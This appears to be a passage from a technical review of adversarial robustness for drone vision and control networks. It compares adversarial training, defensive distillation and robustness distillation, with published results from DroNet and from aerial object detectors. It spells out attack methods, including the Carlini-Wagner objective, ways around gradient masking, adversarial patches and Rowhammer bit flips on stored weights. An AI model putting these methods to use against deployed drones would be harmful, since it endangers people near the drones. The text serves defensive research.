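For a DroNet frame of 40,000 pixels, with an average $|w_i|$ of 0.001 and a budget of 0.005, the shift is 40,000 × 0.001 × 0.005 = 0.2, enough to turn the drone by 18 degrees if it persists.

The same arithmetic explains why random noise is a poor substitute. If every weight has the same size and each pixel moves up or down by 0.005 at random, the effects mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.001. The worst case is 200 times larger, and training on noise almost never includes anything close to it.

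For squared error, Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, give the worst-case loss exactly:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\bigl(y - w\cdot(x+\delta)\bigr)^2 = \Bigl(|y - w\cdot x| + \varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\Bigr)^2$$

The attacker adds the largest possible shift to the model's existing error. Minimising the resulting loss therefore penalises large weights, much as Lasso regression does.

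Suppose the model above has a typical error of 0.10 on clean images. Its worst-case loss is (0.10 + 0.20)² = 0.09. A second model with weights half as large has a clean error of 0.12 and a shift of only 0.10, so its worst-case loss is (0.12 + 0.10)² ≈ 0.048. Ordinary training would select the first model, while adversarial training would select the second because its smaller shift outweighs its higher clean error.

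Adversarial training with a large budget can produce a model that ignores the camera. A model whose weights are all zero always steers straight ahead, whatever the pixels are. On DroNet's test images, this gives an error of 0.213, or a squared error of about 0.045. That is slightly lower than the worst-case loss of either model above, so the zero-weight model would rank best of the three on that measure. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that above a certain budget, which depends on the data, zero weights are always optimal for a linear model. A deep network can more easily avoid this, because it can be insensitive to small changes and still respond to large ones.

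The penalty also lasts longer in regression than in classification. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, for a simple linear classifier, the penalty can fade once the model is confident enough that a small shift no longer changes the answer. Even a small shift changes a steering output, so the loss above is still $(\varepsilon\sum|w_i|)^2$ when the clean error is zero. This suggests that making a network like DroNet robust may reduce the accuracy of its steering output more than that of its collision output.

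The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so it is zero when the network's prediction for an image is exactly right. A one-step attack on that image does nothing, even if some other perturbation could shift the output by 0.2. PGD's random starting point avoids this problem.

In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) adapted PGD training to a regression network for a simulated, centimetre-scale gliding drone. The network takes six numbers describing the drone's motion, not camera images, and moves the drone's centre of mass to keep it on a sloping path. They replaced the classification loss with root-mean-square error and added a penalty on the largest ratio of output change to input change that the attack found. For a linear model with weights $w_i$ and an attack budget that limits each input separately, the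 largest possible ratio is $\sum|w_i|$.

Kessler and colleagues then used a verification program to prove limits on how far the output could move near each training point. At one strict setting, the program could prove the limit for 23.9% of the points for the adversarially trained network, compared with 17.0% for an ordinarily trained one. A separate calculation, for a narrow range of starting heights, showed that the adversarially trained controller would bring the drone within the target distance of its path after 20 seconds, but could not show this for the ordinary one. They caution that part of this difference may come from how well each network had learned the basic task.

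### Fresh perturbations and stored ones

The min-max objective requires new perturbations throughout training, because the worst perturbation depends on the current weights. Goodfellow and colleagues already updated their attacked images continually to match the latest version of the network. The term "adversarial training" also covers a simpler procedure, in which the developer attacks the finished network once, adds the altered images to the training set and retrains.

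Speed is one reason to use a stored set. Tian and colleagues' OTA attack takes 7.42 seconds per image, so perturbing 70,000 training images once would take six days, and true min-max training would repeat this on every pass through the data. FNA would take about two hours per pass.

Training on a stored set of perturbations can leave the linear model vulnerable to new ones. The stored perturbations brighten the pixels that had positive weights in the old model and darken those that had negative weights. Retraining could reverse the sign of half the weights, so that the perturbations' effects on the output cancel out. The model would then be immune to every stored image, but $\sum|w_i|$ would still be 40, so an attacker who computed a new perturbation from the new weights could still shift the output by 0.2.

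A test on old perturbations can make a network look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network was 86.0% accurate on images perturbed to fool an ordinarily trained copy, almost the same as on clean images. When they computed the attack on the robust network itself, with the same number of steps, accuracy fell to 50.0%. They also point out that training on perturbations from similar networks does not stop a white-box attacker, who can reliably find new ones with PGD.

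A stored set can still help against an attacker who has only a copy of the old network and does not adapt. *IPG* (2025) describes retraining an object detector on a dataset in which half the images were clean and half had adversarial patches. The even split was meant to protect accuracy on clean images, but accuracy still fell somewhat on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs.

### Detecting objects from the air

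Drones also use vision networks to find cars and people on the ground. An object detector draws a box around each object and gives it a confidence score, and an attacker can try to lower that score with a printed patch. The attack budget is then the patch's area, and the attacker can change the pixels inside it by any amount.

Training on small changes to the whole image gives limited protection against patches. In *PBCAT* (2025), a detector trained on patch-shaped perturbations had an average precision of 58.0% under a patch attack, compared with 29.9% for one trained on ordinary pixel perturbations. The test used photographs of pedestrians rather than aerial images. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that earlier adversarial training schemes for detectors all reduced accuracy. RobustDet, a detector with a modified architecture, did better, but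 its score still dropped by at least 20 points under attack.

Aerial detection also suffers from a shortage of labelled images. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *ARMOR: Manifold-Oriented Training for Adversarially Robust Aerial Object Detection under Data Scarcity*. Their method is unrelated to Dash and colleagues' flight policy of the same name. They had 780 training images from a fixed camera above a street, and the attacker wanted to hide a car by putting a patch on its roof. Adversarial fine-tuning was highly unstable with so little data and gave poor results in every test.

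Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the inner maximisation with a simpler method, placing patches of random pixels on the cars during training and, in some phases, blacking out everything outside the labelled boxes. This is not min-max training, because the method does not search for the worst patch. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning by the average confidence assigned to real cars. Detectors usually report an object when its confidence is above 0.50.

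| Test | Clean, ordinary | Clean, defended | Patched, ordinary | Patched, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street camera, patch optimised against the defence | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Moving drone above a car park, patch optimised against the defence | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Street camera, printed patch | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Printed patch with motion blur | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

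The printed patches in the last two rows were designed for an undefended detector, so those rows test a weaker attacker. In the first test, random patches alone raised confidence only from 0.14 to 0.25, and most of the gain came from removing the background. When Wang and colleagues started the patch search from random pixels, the strongest patch reduced the defended detector's average confidence to 0.48, just under the usual threshold.

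The defence does little harm to performance on clean images without blur, but with motion blur it lowers clean confidence from 0.95 to 0.65. This is a serious drawback for a camera on a moving drone.

### Perception on single-board computers

A small drone may also need a compressed network. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and computation but changes the network slightly. *Categorical-Parallel Adversarial Defense for Perception Models on Single-Board Embedded Unmanned Vehicles* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) proposed Ca-PAT, which combines quantisation and adversarial training in one process. Ca-PAT limits how strongly the output can respond to input changes, with a separate limit for each category of object.

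They compared it with several existing methods, including TRADES, which explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness, and a method based on work by Salman and colleagues. Higher scores are better, and the attack columns give the number of attack steps.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 | PGD, 100 | Ensemble of attacks, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.49 | 2.61 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| TRADES | 23.05 | 13.69 | 9.36 | 17.31 |
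| Salman | 21.71 | 20.05 | 12.17 | 16.43 |
| Ca-PAT | 22.33 | 19.07 | 17.12 | 16.83 |

All three defences lose about 30% of the clean score. Ca-PAT's advantage is clearest against 100-step PGD. The Salman method does slightly better than Ca-PAT against 20-step PGD, and TRADES does slightly better than Ca-PAT against the ensemble.

TRADES scores almost twice as high against the ensemble as against PGD alone, which is hard to explain because the ensemble includes an improved version of PGD and should do at least as much damage. One of the attacks may not have been working at full strength, which makes the ranking of the defences uncertain. Li, Fan and colleagues ran these experiments on a desktop graphics card and a server processor, so the scores do not measure how the networks perform on a single-board computer.

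### FortiSky: errors in the stored weights

*FortiSky* (Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) uses adversarial training to defend against attacks on the network's weights. The attacker runs a malicious program on the drone's computer and uses Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. The camera images remain correct. The budget $\varepsilon$ is the number of flipped bits, with at most one per weight. The main network occupies 1.1 megabytes, or roughly nine million bits, so 40 flips change about four bits in a million.

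Wan and colleagues also wanted to save energy by lowering the processor's voltage, which causes random bit errors in memory. The faulty cells differ from chip to chip but stay the same over time, so they train the network in two stages. Before deployment, each update combines a gradient from the intact weights with one from weights containing harmful bit flips, which are computed anew for each update. The drone then continues learning on its own chip at low voltage so the network adapts to that chip's faults.

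The network is a flight policy, trained by reinforcement learning, that chooses among 25 actions to reach a destination without hitting obstacles. Wan and colleagues tested it in a simulator based on AirSim, with 500 flights per scenario. The table shows the share of successful flights in a group of drones under each kind of error.

| Training | 40 harmful flips | Low-voltage errors |
|---|---|---|
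| Neither error | 26.8% | 67.6% |
| Harmful flips only | 90.4% | 69.2% |
| Low-voltage errors only | 71.2% | 90.4% |
| Both, before deployment | 83.6% | 89.2% |
| FortiSky's two stages | 90.4% | 90.2% |

Wan and colleagues conclude that training for one kind of error gives little protection against the other. Their results support this in only one direction. Training on harmful flips raised success under low-voltage errors by 1.6 points, but training on low-voltage errors raised success under harmful flips by 44.4 points. They give a 95% error margin of 1.3 points. The margin would be about 2.6 points for 500 independent flights with a 90% success rate, which is still far too small to explain the difference.

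With both kinds of error present, FortiSky completed 90.4% of flights in the standard environment, compared with 90.6% for an ordinary policy without errors. It used 14.6% less flight energy than that policy, and processing energy fell by a factor of 3.73. However, its success rate dropped below 60% with 160 harmful flips. FortiSky was not tested against altered camera images, so its results don't show whether it protects against attacks such as FNA.

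### Training time and onboard computation

Each PGD step requires an extra forward and backward pass. Training with seven steps takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and training with three steps about four times as much. A single-step method only doubles the computation, which is why researchers keep trying to make such methods reliable. Chen and Chu, in *Adversarial Defense in Aerial Detection*, object that retraining is slow and never ends. They propose combining optical, infrared and radar detections instead, but tested this only with assumed detection probabilities.

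In flight, an adversarially trained network needs no more computation than an ordinary one of the same size. Some other defences need more, such as randomised smoothing, which averages the network's outputs over many noisy copies of an image and can require thousands of evaluations per frame, according to Wang and colleagues.

The drone may still need more onboard computing resources if robustness requires a larger network. Wang and colleagues tried their training method on a 5-megabyte detector as well as their main 241-megabyte one. Under a patch attack, the small detector's average confidence was 0.68, compared with 0.55 after ordinary fine-tuning, and its confidence on clean images did not fall. However, they had designed the patch for the larger detector, and one designed for the small detector could be more effective.

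## Defensive distillation and why it failed on image classifiers

Adversarial training is slow because the program has to compute new perturbations throughout training. Defensive distillation avoids this step because the developer trains two networks, one after the other, on ordinary images and never has to run an attack. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed it for image classifiers in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). In their tests, it cut an attack's success rate from about 95% to under 0.5% on one network. The following year, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that slightly different attacks still worked.

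### Temperature and soft labels

A classifier computes a score for each class, also called a logit. Its last layer, the softmax, turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_N$ into probabilities:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{l} e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together. If two classes have scores of 5 and 0, their probabilities are 99.3% and 0.7% at $T = 1$, but 56% and 44% at $T = 20$.

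Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the images and their correct labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 20.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and record its probabilities. These "soft labels" replace the original ones. A badly written 7 might get the label "60% seven, 40% one".
3. Train a second network, the student, on the soft labels. It has the same architecture as the teacher and uses the same temperature.
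4. Set the temperature back to 1 and deploy the student.

An ordinary label trains the network to give every other class a probability of zero, even if the image resembles several classes. Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to prevent this overconfidence, so that the student would fit the training images less tightly and react less to small changes. They also derived how strongly pixel $j$ affects the probability of class $i$:

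$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{F_i}{T}\Bigl(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l F_l\,\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\Bigr)$$

For fixed scores, a higher temperature reduces this effect. But training changes the scores, and the deployed student runs at a temperature of 1. Papernot and colleagues expected the lower sensitivity to persist in the student's weights, but described this as an intuition that needed further formal analysis.

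### The reported results

Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation on two nine-layer networks, one for MNIST's handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10. Their attack tried to make the network assign an image to a particular wrong class. It measured how strongly each pixel affected each output, much as FNA later did for DroNet, and then made large changes to the most influential pixels, altering at most 112 input values. They made 900 attempts at each temperature, trying all nine wrong classes for each of 100 images.

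| Training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Distillation changed accuracy on clean images by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and colleagues reported that it shrank the gradients by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 8 had an average gradient below $10^{-40}$ on the ordinary network, compared with 7,908 on the network distilled at $T = 100$.

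At $T = 1$, distillation gave almost no protection, so training on another network's outputs helped little without a high temperature. The student's confidence also rose with temperature, even though the method was meant to prevent overconfidence. On CIFAR-10 at $T = 20$, average confidence was 81.06%, counting every wrong answer as zero. The network was right 81.39% of the time, so its confidence in its correct answers must have averaged more than 99%.

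### Why the gradients vanish

With only two classes, the probability $p$ of the first depends only on the gap between the scores, $d = z_1 - z_2$. At a temperature of 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial x_j}$$

Suppose an ordinary network gives an image a gap of 5. Then $p$ is 0.9933 and the factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.0066, which is small but usable.

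A student trained at $T = 20$ needs a gap of 100 to produce the same probability, because the softmax divides the scores by 20. Deployment removes the division but leaves the gap at 100, so $p(1-p)$ falls to about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. A program that uses 32-bit numbers rounds $p$ to exactly 1 and computes a gradient of zero. The fast gradient sign method uses only the gradient's sign, which is zero when the gradient is zero, so the attack leaves the image unchanged.

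The decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, is at $d = 0$, and multiplying every score by 20 does not move it. Suppose the attacker can reduce the ordinary network's gap by 500 per unit of perturbation budget. A budget of 0.01 then closes the gap of 5. With all scores multiplied by 20, the gap is 100 but shrinks by 10,000 per unit, so a budget of 0.01 also closes it. The same perturbation therefore fools the student, even though its gradients make it look extremely insensitive.

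Real students behave much like this simple model. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the absolute values of an image's scores added up to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary MNIST network and 482 for one distilled at $T = 100$, an 83-fold increase.

### Carlini and Wagner's attacks

Carlini and Wagner's first attack slightly modified the one Papernot and colleagues had used. It divides the student's scores by $T$ before computing the softmax, which restores the gap of 5 in the example above and makes the gradient usable again. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels. At $T = 100$, the modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed an average of 36 pixels, or 4.7% of the image. On an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels. They had tuned the attack to distilled networks, so the higher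 success rate does not prove that distillation made the network weaker, but there was no sign of extra protection.

Replacing the probabilities with the raw scores would not alone have repaired the original attack. That attack weights all score changes equally, so raising an unlikely class from −100 to −90 counts as much as lowering the leading class from 10 to 0, although only the second change is likely to affect the predicted class. Distillation makes the problem worse by enlarging all the scores.

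Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then designed attacks that use the raw scores correctly. For a chosen wrong class $t$, the main one minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\Bigl(\max_{i\ne t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; 0\Bigr)$$

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second measures how far the score of class $t$ is below the highest score among the other classes, and becomes zero once $t$ reaches that score. The objective does not use softmax, so the gradient does not vanish. The OTA attack on DroNet has the same structure, but with a required output change instead of a wrong class.

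Carlini and Wagner wrote three versions of their attack, each minimising a different measure of the change to the image. All three succeeded on 100% of images, against both ordinary networks and networks distilled at $T = 100$. The table gives the average change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure of the change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
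|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| Euclidean length | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Largest change to any pixel | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

The paper concludes that distillation added almost no value. The MNIST results support this fairly well, but on CIFAR-10 the attacker needed a change about 80% larger by two of the three measures, which is more than "almost no value" suggests. Distillation was still a weak defence, since a change of 0.023 is only about 6 of 256 brightness levels.

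They also repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST, with temperatures from 1 to 100. The original attack failed more often as the temperature rose, just as Papernot and colleagues had found. The size of the perturbation the new attack needed was practically unrelated to temperature, with a correlation of −0.05.

*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also stops the fast gradient sign method. Zero gradients do not fully explain this, since the defence kept working against this method even after division by $T$, according to Carlini and Wagner, who did not know why. The defence still fails, because an attacker can use a different method.

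### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation became a standard example of gradient masking, a term from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). A defence masks gradients when it removes the information an attack uses to find harmful perturbations, but those perturbations still exist.

An attacker can get around this by finding the perturbation on another network. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, the attacker trains an undefended substitute to imitate the distilled network, computes perturbations on the substitute and uses them against the original. Carlini and Wagner similarly searched for perturbed images that an ordinary MNIST network misclassified by a wide margin. When the wrong class led by 40 points in the raw scores, every image also fooled the distilled network. Against a second ordinary network, a lead of 20 was enough. *Decision-Based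 Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes an attack that needs only the network's final decision, not its gradients, and it also defeated defensive distillation.

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a new version that keeps the temperature at 1. They ran the teacher several times on each image, switching off random neurons each time, and measured how much its scores varied. For images whose scores varied widely, the student learned to assign some probability to an extra "outlier" class. The student was 97.28% accurate on clean MNIST images, compared with 98.41% for an ordinary network. It withstood many small perturbations, and attacks computed on other networks did about as well as direct ones, which suggests that it was not masking gradients. One attack could still succeed at certain settings,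 and they called their evaluation preliminary. An outlier class would also be of limited use for steering, since a drone that rejects an image still needs a command.

Carlini and Wagner concluded from this case that stopping existing attacks is not enough for any defence. Its designers should work out why those attacks fail and then test it against attacks aimed specifically at that defence. Carlini and Wagner recommended running a strong attack directly on the defended network and checking whether high-confidence perturbations from an undefended network also fool the defended one.

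*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that were supposed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven of them relied on a form of gradient masking.

### Distillation for speed and for robustness

Two other methods are also called distillation, and evidence about one does not carry over to another.

| Method | Teacher | Student | Student's training images | Purpose |
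|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Ordinary network | Same architecture | Clean | Less sensitivity to small changes |
| Compression | Large ordinary network | Smaller | Clean | Speed |
| Robustness distillation | Adversarially trained network, usually large | Usually smaller | Perturbed | Robustness in a small network |

According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), Hinton and colleagues introduced distillation to compress models by transferring what a large teacher network has learned to a smaller student network. The student learns from a weighted mixture of the correct labels and the teacher's probabilities, which both help accuracy, but nothing in this training is designed to make the student resist attacks.

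A smaller network is especially useful where each operation is slow. In *Enhancing Privacy and Security of Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2024), for example, a drone's navigation network processes encrypted camera images, which protects them from eavesdroppers but slows computation. Compression could make such a network faster without making it harder to fool.

Robustness distillation combines a teacher with the min-max training described in the previous section. In a simplified form, the student solves

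$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(x+\delta)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The student therefore learns to give the teacher's answer even when an attacker has altered the image. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* credits Goldblum and colleagues with the first such method. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) describes adversarial training as the source of the robustness and distillation as an efficient way to pass it on.

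Some flight policies also learn from a teacher, one that sees information available only in simulation. That is a different technique again.

### Robustness distillation in 2025 and 2026

In *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two compact student networks on CIFAR-10, including MobileNetV2, which Google designed for phones. Their method computes two altered versions of each training image. One makes the student's output differ as much as possible from the teacher's. The other keeps the teacher's confidence in the correct class at least as high as on the clean image. They trained the student on the teacher's outputs for both versions. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8 brightness levels.

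| Network | Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 95.28% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial (PGD) | 82.50% | 48.04% |
| ResNet-18 | Robustness distillation | 82.96% | 52.46% |
| MobileNetV2 | Ordinary | 91.82% | 0.00% |
| MobileNetV2 | Adversarial (PGD) | 79.99% | 45.11% |
| MobileNetV2 | Robustness distillation | 82.19% | 50.86% |
| Teacher (larger) | Adversarial | 84.75% | 54.33% |

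Both students came within 4 points of the teacher's robustness. Part of the gain over PGD came from the teacher's training method, which is better than plain PGD. That method reached 50.01% on ResNet-18 without a teacher, and distillation added about 2.5 points.

A more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) trained ResNet-18 students with several teachers. A teacher with 56.94% accuracy under AutoAttack produced a student with 52.21%, while a teacher with 73.71% produced a student with only 44.07%, less than the 46.46% reached by a network trained with TRADES and no teacher.

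The stronger teacher gave very confident answers even on images perturbed to fool the student. Its soft labels were therefore close to ordinary labels, and the student overfitted. Its robustness kept improving on the training images but fell on new ones. Lee and Chung gave more weight to training images on which the teacher was uncertain after the perturbation, which raised the student's score to 50.34%.

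A student trained with this weighting and a different strong teacher was also tested for gradient masking, the problem that made defensive distillation fail. It scored 50.35% under AutoAttack and between 55% and 60% under three black-box attacks that only query the network. If the student had been masking its gradients, the black-box attacks would probably have lowered its score more than the white-box ones.

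In a follow-up, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) traced the overfitting to training images that a student cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained each architecture 60 times, using six methods. MobileNetV2 failed on the same 8,979 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images every time, compared with 1,559 for a much larger network. If the teacher is confident about these images, the student can match it only by memorising irrelevant details. The choice of teacher made more difference than the choice of distillation method. Across five methods, students averaged 40.68% accuracy under AutoAttack with a confident teacher and 50.59% with an uncertain one.

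This matters for drones because smaller networks have more of these unlearnable images. A developer who picks the most robust teacher may end up with a worse student. The scores are comparable only within each study. ResNet-18 with plain PGD training scored 48.04% in Li, Liu and colleagues' experiments and 40.85% in Lee and Chung's 2025 experiments. All of these results come from classifying small photographs, not drone images.

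### A steering output has no softmax

Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that their method works only for networks that output a probability distribution computed with a temperature. They called extending it beyond classification "not trivial" because it would need a substitute for the probabilities. DroNet's steering output is a single number with no softmax, so it has no probabilities or temperature.

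Changing the temperature between training and deployment does not change a classifier's answer, which depends only on which score is highest. Multiplying all the scores by 20 changes only the confidence. A steering command depends on the size of the output, so rescaling changes the command itself. If a developer divided the output by 20 during training and left out the division in flight, a command to turn 2 degrees would become a command to turn 40.

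A steering output also gives a student less information. A soft label can show that a 7 looks partly like a 1, but a teacher's steering output of 0.12 doesn't indicate which other angles were plausible. That output differs from the original label only by the teacher's error, which may be smoother than the noise in human steering data but could also be a mistake that the student copies.

DroNet's collision output is a probability, so a developer could apply a temperature to it. But the drone's speed depends on the probability itself, not just on whether it is above one half. Suppose a student trained at $T = 20$ gives a collision probability of 0.6, so the drone flies at 40% of its maximum speed. At a temperature of 1, the same scores give a probability of 0.9997, and the drone nearly stops. A probability of 0.4 would become 0.0003, and the drone would speed up to almost its maximum.

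A developer can also reduce a network's sensitivity without temperature. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a version of distillation for reinforcement-learning policies that penalizes large gradients with respect to the input. This penalty does not require a softmax, but small gradients alone do not prove robustness. According to the survey, defensive distillation is insufficient without other protection. Tian and colleagues nevertheless adapted it to regression and tested it on DroNet.

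## The two defences compared on drone regression networks

Tian and colleagues tested both defences on DroNet against OTA, the slower of their two attacks, which searches for an image that moves the network's outputs by at least a threshold τ. According to Marcello's slides, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 99.93% to 61.24% at τ = 0.25, while adversarial training cut it only to 97.61%. This difference is hard to interpret because OTA can fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness.

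### A distillation loss without a temperature

Tian and colleagues first trained an ordinary DroNet, $F$, and then trained a second network of the same architecture, $F'$, to copy it. The second network minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\lambda\,\|z_i - z'_i\| + \|F(x_i) - F'(x_i)\|\Bigr)$$

The first term is the difference between the two networks' activations, the numbers that each network's last dense layer computes for training image $x_i$. The second term is the difference between their outputs for that image. The factor $\lambda$ sets the weight of the first term.

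Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, had used the same loss on networks that steer cars. They noticed that images with similar steering outputs could produce unrelated activations. The activations therefore give the student information that a single steering number lacks, and they replace the soft labels used to distil a classifier.

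$\lambda$ weights the activation term in the loss. Marcello and Deng et al. both call it a temperature, but it never rescales the network's scores. If the activations differ by 2 and the outputs by 0.05, the activation term contributes 0.2 to the loss at $\lambda = 0.1$, four times as much as the output term. At $\lambda = 1$, it contributes 40 times as much as the output term. The best value depends on the size of a network's activations, so a developer can't simply reuse one that worked for another network.

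The loss does not reward low sensitivity, although Marcello expects distillation to reduce the gradients. The student has the teacher's architecture, so an exact copy of the teacher's weights would give zero loss for any $\lambda$ and keep all of the teacher's weaknesses. Any extra robustness has to come from an imperfect copy, for example because the student started from different weights or stopped training early. The loss also contains no ground-truth values to offset the teacher's errors.

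It is also unclear which layer $z$ refers to. The only dense layers in the architecture Loquercio and colleagues describe are the two that produce the steering angle and the collision probability. If $z$ is the output of those layers, the activation term largely repeats the output term. But Marcello describes $z$ as internal, so it is more likely to be the image features that both outputs share.

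### The results on DroNet

Adversarial training reduced OTA's success rate at every threshold, but never by more than 8 percentage points.

| Required output change (τ) | No defence | Adversarial training | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 98.21% | 1.79 |
| 0.25 | 99.93% | 97.61% | 2.32 |
| 0.5 | 98.45% | 92.15% | 6.30 |
| 0.75 | 93.66% | 87.63% | 6.03 |
| 1.0 | 89.15% | 81.32% | 7.83 |

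The results for distillation are all for τ = 0.25, so the two defences can only be compared there.

| Weight on activations (λ) | Attack success rate | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.93% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 96.71% | 3.22 |
| 0.1 | 61.24% | 38.69 |
| 0.5 | 73.50% | 26.43 |
| 1.0 | 82.88% | 17.05 |

Ordinary training took 4.12 hours, distillation 8.46 and adversarial training 16.52. Distillation took about as long as one would expect for training two networks in a row.

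At τ = 0.25, adversarial training gained 2.32 points for 12.40 extra hours, or 0.19 points per hour. Distillation with the best λ gained 38.69 points for 4.34 extra hours, or 8.9 points per hour, nearly 48 times as much. That rate overstates distillation's efficiency, because finding the best λ meant training four students. If each took 4.34 hours, the rate falls to 2.2 points per hour, still about 12 times the rate for adversarial training. A developer trains the network once, on the ground, so a difference of a few hours matters much less than whether the protection is real.

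### One retraining on stored images

Tian and colleagues used the simpler form of adversarial training, which uses a stored set of adversarial images. They generated the images with OTA against the already trained DroNet, then retrained it on them once.

Marcello notes that the training conditions are unclear. The reported time gives some idea of the scale. At OTA's speed of 7.42 seconds per image, 12.40 hours is enough to perturb about 6,000 images, even if the retraining itself took no time. DroNet's two datasets contain about 100,000 images. Either Tian and colleagues perturbed only a small share of them, or the 16.52 hours exclude the attack time.

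Marcello's summary calls the retraining dataset "augmented", which suggests a mixture of clean and perturbed images, but the algorithm on the same slide retrains on the perturbed images alone. Marcello also does not specify which τ the training images had to reach, or whether the same retrained network was tested at all five thresholds. These results are weak evidence about what PGD training with fresh perturbations would do for DroNet.

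### Why OTA can fail on a network that is not robust

OTA has no perturbation budget, and a change in the collision probability alone can satisfy it. A working DroNet gives a probability near 0 for a clear road and near 1 for a close obstacle. Whatever image the attacker starts with, its collision probability will therefore differ from one of these two values by about 0.5 or more, twice the threshold τ = 0.25.

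So a successful adversarial image exists for practically every starting image, as long as the defended network can still distinguish an obstacle from a clear road. OTA failed on 38.76% of images against the distilled network and 2.39% after adversarial training because its search missed adversarial images that exist.

A failed search could still indicate robustness if the defended network needs a much larger perturbation. Checking this requires comparing how much the attacker had to change the image for each network. Marcello gives that figure for the undefended network, but not for either defended one.

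The search can also fail because the gradients are small. In the algorithm that Marcello reproduces, each of OTA's steps is 0.0001 times the gradient of its penalty. If the gradient is half as large, each step is half as long and each unit of movement changes the output half as much, so the output moves about a quarter as far in the same number of steps. An attacker could compensate by taking longer steps or more of them. The penalty weight might already compensate, since it multiplies the penalty in the full objective, but it does not appear in the step that Marcello gives.

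For the steering output, a smaller gradient means the network reacts less to small changes. The collision output is a probability, so a network that is very confident about collisions could instead have masked gradients, as a distilled classifier does. Rerunning the attack with more steps and several step sizes would help to separate the two effects. FNA, which makes a change of fixed size, would also help, but both tables of defence results cover only OTA.

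### Whether the attack was aimed at the defended network

As Carlini and Wagner showed for classifiers, a defence can look strong only because the experimenter has not adapted the attack to it. Marcello does not specify whether Tian and colleagues reran OTA on each defended DroNet or reused images computed on the original.

The 97.61% success rate after adversarial training probably comes from rerunning OTA against the newly trained network. The network had just trained on OTA images, so it would be surprising if that many of them still worked unadjusted. Marcello also notes that OTA can still find adversarial examples after this training, which implies a new search.

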